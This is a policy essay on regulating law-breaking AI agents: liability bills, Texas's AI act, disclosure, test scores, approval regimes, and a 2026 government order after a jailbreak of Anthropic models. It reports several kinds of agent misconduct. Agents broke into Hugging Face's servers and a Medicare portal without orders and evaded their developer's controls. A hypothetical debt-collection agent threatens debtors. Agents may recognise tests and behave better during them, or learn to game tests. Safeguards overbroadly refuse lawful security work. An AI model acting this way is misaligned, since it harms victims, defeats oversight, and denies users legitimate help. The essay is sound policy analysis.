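Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that supporters of the Senate proposals argued that civil and criminal liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks. OpenAI told Roll Call that it would work with Hawley and others on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", which doesn't commit it to his bill. Hawley complained at the hearing that AI executives admit their products are out of control and then deny responsibility for them. He also criticised the industry for seeking an exemption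 from antitrust law, LaCasse reports. Companies could use such an exemption to agree on safety measures, but also on slower or more expensive products.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that Hawley's 2025 bills would set back American AI and the economy. The Judiciary Committee's summary answers that the AI LEAD Act prescribes no particular steps and leaves each company to find its own. That is an advantage over detailed regulation, but a start-up that can't afford a lawsuit, even one it would win, might still abandon a useful agent.

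Strict liability could have much the same effect as a ban on open-weight models. A developer that has released its model can't monitor the copies, recall them or stop people from removing the safeguards, so it has no way to limit what it might owe. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote to policymakers opposing such a ban, according to 葉. They said that open models strengthen defences against attack. Hugging Face's experience supports this, since it needed an open model to investigate the breach.

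Legislators could reply that a developer knows all this before it releases the model, so liability should discourage the release if the expected harm is greater than the benefit. But the developer would pay for most of the harm, while defenders and researchers would get many of the benefits for free. A negligence rule that counted those benefits would suit open models better, as would a rule that made whoever removed the safeguards liable.

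Some in Congress want to reduce developers' liability instead. A bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would give developers conditional immunity from civil suits when licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their products, PYMNTS reports. To qualify, developers would have to publish a model's key design specifications and a model card, which describes what the model can and can't do. Immunity makes some sense when a doctor checks a suggested diagnosis, because she is trained to notice mistakes and can be sued herself, but much less when an agent acts thousands of times before any professional reviews its actions.

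Federal law could also undo what the states have done. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A federal duty of care would help claimants in states where courts doubt that developers owe them one. But if only the government could enforce that duty, and the same law cancelled AB 316, a Californian harmed by an agent could be worse off than before.

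## Rules that would bar unlawful agents before they are used

Easier lawsuits don't change the incentives of a company that can't pay, or of one whose victims never find out who harmed them. A rule that applies before anybody uses an agent could restrain both kinds of company, because it doesn't depend on a victim coming forward. Legislators could write such a rule narrowly or broadly.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Which laws the agent must follow | How officials measure compliance | What happens on failure |
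|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas's ban on encouraging crime | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in the state | None, since the rule concerns the company's aims | The attorney general investigates complaints | Time to fix the problem, then penalties |
| Disclosure | Developers | Whichever laws the developer names | The developer publishes its own tests | Penalties for silence or lies, but not for a bad result |
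| Minimum test score | Developers, perhaps deployers | A fixed list | A standard test | No release until the agent passes |
| Approval regulation | Developers, perhaps deployers | Whichever laws the regulator considers necessary | The regulator judges all the evidence | No release, or withdrawal of an earlier approval |

### Texas and the intention to encourage crime

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person to" commit a crime, harm somebody else or harm themselves. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* calls it business-friendly and much narrower than Colorado's AI law. But Tech Policy Press points out that the Act binds ordinary Texan businesses that use AI as well as the companies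 that build it.

This ban would not cover the debt collector's agent, because an owner who asked only for as much money as possible did not intend anyone to commit a crime. The ban also concerns AI that encourages *a person* to break the law, whereas this agent breaks the law itself. It would therefore probably not cover the threats even if the owner had ordered them, although he would still be guilty of extortion under ordinary criminal law. Courts must read the Act broadly, but a judge would have to go far beyond its ordinary meaning to count the software as the person it encouraged.

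Enforcement is also mild. Only the attorney general can enforce the ban, and he must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. An agent that sends 100,000 messages a year would send about 16,000 in that time. A company that fixes the problem and documents the repair pays nothing. Otherwise, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, with more for each day a violation continues. The attorney general can't seek a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed.

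A company also has a defence if it discovered the violation through its own testing. This is sensible, because companies would have a reason not to test if they could be penalised for any violation they found.

Texas could close the main gap by forbidding companies to deploy an agent that they have reason to know will itself commit crimes. A court would then need to know how likely the agent was to commit them.

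### Publishing the results

Developers could supply that information. Besides disclosure, O'Keefe and colleagues would consider requiring each developer to write and assess a plan of precautions for keeping its agents sufficiently law-following.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed a similar system for catastrophic risks. Large developers would publish test results with each major new model, report on their overall risks every six months and certify each year that they had followed their own safety plans. An independent evaluator would read the full report, including the parts withheld from the public, and publish an opinion on it. Penalties for skipping the tests or reports would rise with the developer's worldwide revenue.

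Suppose a law applied this to ordinary crimes, and the software company had to publish that its agent threatened debtors in 2 of 1,000 simulated campaigns. A collector who bought the agent and never read its messages could hardly claim that the threats were unforeseeable. An insurer could more easily see how careful its customers are, and could charge more for this agent than for a safer one. Disclosure would strengthen lawsuits at a fairly low cost.

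But the company could still sell the agent, and a collector with few assets might buy it. Criminals would also learn which agents obey illegal orders, but this is a minor drawback because they can find out by testing them, and Rivasseau has already published a list of the agents that obey for one crime.

A bigger problem is that developers would choose tests that make their agents look good. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no deliberate violations in Li and colleagues' scenarios, yet Andon Labs saw it behave badly in a business simulation. Disclosure would work much better if every developer had to run the same tests and outsiders ran some of them.

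### A minimum score

Once a common test exists, a government could make permission to deploy an agent depend on its score. O'Keefe and colleagues are most enthusiastic about doing this for government agents, but it would work the same way for private ones.

Someone would have to choose which laws agents must follow. O'Keefe and colleagues say that requiring agents to obey every law might be too burdensome, and that it matters much more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking. A reasonable list for private agents might start with the laws against threats of violence, extortion, fraud and breaking into computers, because these crimes do serious harm and an agent can commit them through a computer.

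A clean record on a small test is weak evidence that an agent follows the law. If an agent commits no violations in *n* independent trials, a regulator can be 95% confident only that its true violation rate is below about 3/*n*. Opus 4.7's 80 clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of one in 27. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

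Running 30,000 simulations is feasible, but making them resemble real work is harder. The Institute for Law & AI warns that benchmark questions can leak into a model's training data and that developers can learn to game a test. The law also differs between places and changes over time, so an agent that passed in Texas might need another test for France. An agent may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Similarly, Volkswagen for years sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A regulator could keep its scenarios secret, replace them often and compare the results with logs from agents already in use.

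The regulator must also decide whether to test the model alone or the product built on it. The model that OpenAI retested after the Hugging Face breach was far safer with ChatGPT's instructions and software than without them, so testing only the bare model would overstate the product's danger. But customers may change the instructions, and testing only the product would miss what happens when they do. A fair compromise would be to test the product on the most permissive settings a customer can choose.

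An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that counted only violations. The test therefore needs a second score, for the lawful jobs the agent completes.

Even a good pass mark would leave some victims. The collection agent in the earlier example met 100 conflicts a year between its target and the law, and broke the law in 20 of them. If the pass mark allowed violations in 1% of conflicts, an agent that only just passed would break the law in one of those 100. If 5,000 collectors used such agents instead, violations would fall from 100,000 a year to 5,000.

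### Approval by a regulator

Under approval regulation, a developer must satisfy a regulator that its agent is safe, much as a drug company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new medicine. The regulator could consider what a score leaves out, such as whether the developer monitors its agents, keeps logs and checks who its customers are. It could approve an agent for scheduling meetings but not for collecting debts. It could also withdraw an approval after an accident.

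This flexibility can cause delays. If a developer replaces its model every six months, a two-month review would take up a third of each model's life. Companies also constantly give their agents new tools and instructions, whereas an approved medicine stays the same. The regulator would have to say which changes need a new approval. If every change needed one, developers might put off safety repairs as well as new features.

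American regulators must also write their rules through a slow public procedure, and companies can challenge those rules in court. Without clear authority from Congress, an AI regulator might spend years defending its first rule while the models it was written for became obsolete.

### The power to block a model in 2026

The United States had no law requiring approval for AI in June 2026, but a government order still led Anthropic to take two models off the market in one evening. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern behind it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled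 both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality.

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found one that gave access to the full hacking ability of Anthropic's more advanced model. David Sacks said that Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. In its view, applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release.

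Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had restored access by 1 July, after the government spent two weeks working with the company on what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "alignment" with American interests.

The order took effect much faster than a court order would have, given that Amazon had no effective order against Perplexity's agent after more than ten months. But Anthropic had no published standard for how resistant to jailbreaks a model had to be, so other developers couldn't learn from the case how to comply. The legal basis was also doubtful. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks Commerce most likely used export rules that let it require a licence by letter, and it is far from clear that remote use of a model counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers other legal bases in case those rules are "a strained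 fit".

An executive order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*). Two weeks later, under government pressure, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 at first only to customers whom the government had vetted. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that the company objected to this as a long-term arrangement. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's unpublished framework for models like GPT-5.6 is "voluntary" in name only.

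A useful ban would have to cover developers' use of their own agents before release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face breach in July, and vetting customers did not prevent it because OpenAI was running those agents in its own tests. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was also internal. These are the clearest examples so far of serious intrusions that nobody ordered, and a rule that applies only when a company releases or sells an agent would have missed both.

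*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced a House bill in July that would create a more regular system. Organisations licensed by the government would assess the largest developers, and a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development as well as its release, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. That power could cover a laboratory's internal tests.

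The Senate negotiators' draft would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, Stan reports. The commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026) reports that the secretary could also send officials to test products. It describes the draft as unlikely to become law because President Trump had said that existing powers were enough.

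Anthropic wrote its own bill, which leaked in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

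| Power to block a model | Who decides | What the government must show | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export order | Commerce Department | No published standard | Used, then lifted |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Imminent catastrophic risk | House bill |
| Senate draft | The government, with a challenge in court | That the model is unsafe, in a sense still under discussion | No text published by mid-September |
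| Anthropic's draft | A federal court | Imminent risk above the thresholds | Leaked draft |

Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving it in use. The evaluators would need no licence, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding assessment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised changes after the criticism.

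The company had good reason to want a judge involved after what happened in June. But its own framework contained a better option for emergencies, a temporary order from the regulator that would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. This would be nearly as fast as the June order and much harder to abuse.

None of these powers would stop the debt collector's agent. It might frighten debtors into paying $10 million, which is 1% of the damage threshold in Anthropic's draft. The Hugging Face breach also fell far short of these thresholds, even though the agents had evaded their developer's controls. Congress could use the same evaluators and emergency orders to require that agents follow the law, but it would have to set a much lower threshold and name the crimes covered.

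### Laws that nobody expects everyone to obey

Legislators sometimes write a rule more broadly than they want it enforced, because a simple rule is easier to draft and administer. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt on this point. Police officers ignore most drivers who are slightly over the speed limit, and people resent cameras that catch everyone, even if they approve of the limit. If every agent obeyed every rule, laws that now cause little trouble could become oppressive. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of European data protection law. Authorities enforce it selectively, and automatic monitoring could make it far stricter than legislators intended.

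Some disobedience also helps the law develop. If Perplexity's agent had refused to enter customers' Amazon accounts, the appeals court would have had no reason to decide whether the hacking laws forbade such access.

Limiting the ban to a short list of serious crimes would answer most of this objection, since hardly anyone wants leeway to commit extortion. But any such list should include hacking, which the Perplexity dispute was about, so the ban should require agents to refuse only clear violations. It would then bar an agent that used a stolen password to enter Hugging Face's servers, but not one that entered an Amazon account with the customer's permission.

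### Unclear and conflicting laws

An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach a conclusion no lawyer would accept, and millions of copies might act on it. If agents instead predict what courts will decide, judges gain great power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge whose ruling changes the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. People would then have a strong reason to pressure that judge.

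Laws also conflict. Colorado law allows shops to sell cannabis for recreational use, but federal law forbids it. An agent that strictly followed federal law would refuse to do such a shop's accounts.

When the law is unclear, the agent could stop, explain the problem and let its user decide. This would slow the agent down, but existing law handles violations that somebody approved much better than ones that nobody ordered. If the collection agency's agent warns the owner that a planned message may be an illegal threat and he tells it to go ahead, he can no longer say he didn't know. Developers would have to reserve the warnings for serious doubts, because users who were constantly asked for permission would soon click "yes" without reading.

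### Unjust laws

In a country where criticising the government is a crime, an agent that obeyed every law would refuse to help a journalist publish criticism of it. People have also broken bad laws in democracies. In the nineteenth-century United States, some people illegally helped enslaved people escape, and they could not have relied on a law-following agent to assist them.

A person could still break an unjust law without the agent's help, because the agent would have to refuse to help with crimes but would not have to report them. But this freedom would shrink if people came to need agents for most of their work. A short list of crimes that agents must refuse is again the better protection, since few people depend on extortion or fraud to resist a dictator, though some might depend on hacking.

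Repressive governments can already order companies to build obedient agents, but a ban on unlawful agents in democracies could make this easier by giving companies the tests and training methods they would need. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries that democratic governments would also misuse the power to check models before release. China's government can veto AI products and what they say, and an American administration could demand similar concessions from companies that need its permission to release a model.

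A published list of crimes, a fixed test and a right of appeal to a court would all limit that danger. The June order had no published standard, which is a reason to write better legislation rather than leave the existing powers as they are.

### Innovation and liberty

RANE warned that American limits on releases could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. A short delay for the few most capable models would be a much smaller burden than a licence for every agent, and developers already do much of the testing. Anthropic says that it and outside testers, including the American and British governments, spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch. A legal test would mainly add the wait for a decision and the risk of failing.

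Liberty is a stronger objection to a ban on possession. To enforce one, the police would have to search private computers for software that may have done nothing wrong. And if only governments and a few approved companies could have powerful agents, everybody else would depend on those governments and companies.

Developers might argue that a model is a form of speech that the government may not block in advance. American courts haven't settled this. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot that allegedly caused a teenager's suicide, declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. A ban would be easier to defend if it covered what agents do, such as breaking into servers, rather than the opinions they express.

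The law of war mostly regulates how armies use weapons and bans a design only in special cases, such as biological weapons, which can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. By the same reasoning, governments should regulate how AI agents are used rather than how they are designed, because an agent with no legal limits can still do lawful work. But the Institute for Law & AI suggests that rules about design may be justified when the people in charge can do little to supervise a system.

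That distinction fits private agents well. If an owner orders an agent to make threats, the law can punish him for that decision. But if he asks only for results and leaves the agent to choose how to get them, a rule about the agent's design can prevent threats he never ordered.

### Lawful work that looks suspicious

Security testers, fraud investigators and defence lawyers work with material that criminals also use, so AI models can refuse to help them, as happened to Hugging Face when it investigated its breach. Anthropic says many users complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad.

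Refusals may also be unfair. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that has learned that men commit more violent crimes than women, and refuses a man's request that it would have accepted from a woman. Such a refusal could break laws against discrimination.

A second score for completing lawful work would expose many of these mistakes, if the test included enough lawful jobs that look suspicious and varied the users. Developers could also give a less restricted agent to verified professionals, such as testers who can prove they have the network owner's permission. Verification would be harder for a freelancer or a student than for a large company, and some criminals would get in with stolen credentials. But this is better than making every agent refuse, because defenders would then have to look for an unrestricted model elsewhere.

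### Models that anyone can alter

A developer could release an open-weight model that passed every test, and somebody could retrain it the next day to stop refusing unlawful requests. A government that tested only the released version would therefore learn little about the agents people actually run.

It could instead require open-weight models to pass after a determined attempt to remove their safeguards. Probably no capable open model could pass with current methods, so the requirement would amount to a ban on them. Researchers would lose models they can inspect, and defenders would lose models like GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used in its investigation. A national ban also wouldn't stop developers abroad, such as the Chinese company that made GLM-5.2.

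A narrower rule would bind whoever alters a model and then supplies it to others. A company that removed the safeguards and sold the result to debt collectors would have to pass the test itself, while a researcher who removed them only for use on her own computer would not. This rule would reach most commercial sellers but miss the amateur who gives an altered model away and the extortionist who downloads it.

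Governments could also make such agents less useful. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government AI agents refuse to deal with any agent that can't prove it is law-following, for instance with an ID that certifies its test score. If banks and large shops did the same, a business would have a strong reason to choose a certified agent, even if owning an uncertified one remained legal. This would affect the extortionist less, because a hospital's stolen records are valuable to him even if the hospital's agent refuses to deal with his.

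### A few developers or millions of users

Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and testing each model costs $5 million. Testing would cost $200 million a year, or $20 for each of ten million business users. If every user instead had to pay $500 to test its own agent, that would cost $5 billion. Officials can also inspect all ten developers' laboratories. Because they cannot inspect ten million offices, they could enforce a ban on use only against the few users who came to their attention, usually after something had gone wrong.

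Developers can't foresee everything their customers will do, however. A software company may connect a tested agent to a phone system, tell it never to give up on a debtor and switch off the warnings. A company that makes changes like these should have to repeat the test. A user who only types instructions could rely on the supplier's test result, unless he knew the agent had no legal limits.

A rule for ordinary crimes should apply to any company that sells agents for work such as debt collection, whatever its size. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. Those thresholds make sense for catastrophic risks, which come mainly from the most capable models, but they exempt the small software company with $4 million in assets, which liability deters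 least. If that company rents its agent from a large laboratory, a test of the laboratory's model would give its customers' debtors some protection. If it builds the agent from an altered open-weight model, nobody would have tested the agent.
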